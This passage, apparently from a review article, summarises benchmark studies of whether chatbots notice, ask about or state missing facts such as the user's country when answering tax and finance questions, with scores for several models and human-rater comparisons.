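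GPT-5.1-mini's score on the English questions rose from 80.6% to 89.0% when the necessary fact was missing. The answer key still contained the original answer, so a model that made the usual assumption without saying so was marked correct. An exam with an American answer key would likewise reward a chatbot that assumed American rules without saying so. When the researchers replaced the original answer with "none of the above", the model's score dropped to 68.2%. On the incomplete Chinese questions, the same change reduced its score from 68.5% to 30.6%.

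Models that chose "none of the above" often failed to identify the missing fact. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose it for 89.1% of the English questions but correctly identified the missing fact in only 20.7%. The best of the eight open models on this measure, the finance model Fin-R1-7B, identified it in 42.5%. A chatbot that detects that something is missing, but not that it is the country, may just say "rules vary, so consult a professional". However, the scores combine all the kinds of missing fact, and the need for a country is more obvious in most tax questions than the need for an accounting standard is in an exam question.

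A chatbot also has to decide which missing facts are worth asking about. *Contextualized Evaluations* took 3,580 questions from five collections used to test chatbots. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them, just over half, needed more context, and generated an average of about nine follow-up questions for each. Human judges rated about three-quarters of a sample of these follow-ups as important. The missing facts included the user's location, age and expertise. Few people would answer nine questions before learning a contribution limit, so a chatbot that asks for the country first has to skip most of the others.

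The same study gave models the answers to these follow-up questions instead of making them ask. Without this context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the raters had it, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. These models are old, but the result matters for how companies test new ones, because a rater who doesn't know that the user lives in Toronto has no reason to mark down a fluent answer about the 401(k).

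### Evidence about the country itself

The most direct evidence is for inferring the user's country. In *LUCid*, models usually gave a suitable answer when an earlier conversation hinted at the country, but the test didn't cover the rest of the proposal, showing users the guess and letting them correct it.

Most of the evidence on asking for missing information comes from company accounts, exam questions and Indian mutual funds. In the test most relevant to jurisdiction, Yadav and colleagues deleted an investor's tax residence. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't ask for it, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have used her answer correctly.

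The Brown audit counted comparisons of countries, and *WildSEEK* passed answers that were prominently labelled as American, but neither study checked whether readers understood the comparisons or labels. Wang and Suresh call for user studies of whether questions, labels and comparisons help people spot a mismatch, and how much extra work they create.

*FinInteract* suggests indirectly that readers may not notice a chatbot's unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators the ambiguous questions and the relevant passages from the accounts, and the annotators reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. A label such as "for US taxpayers" should be easier to spot, but whether a chatbot can safely answer before asking depends on how many readers act on it.
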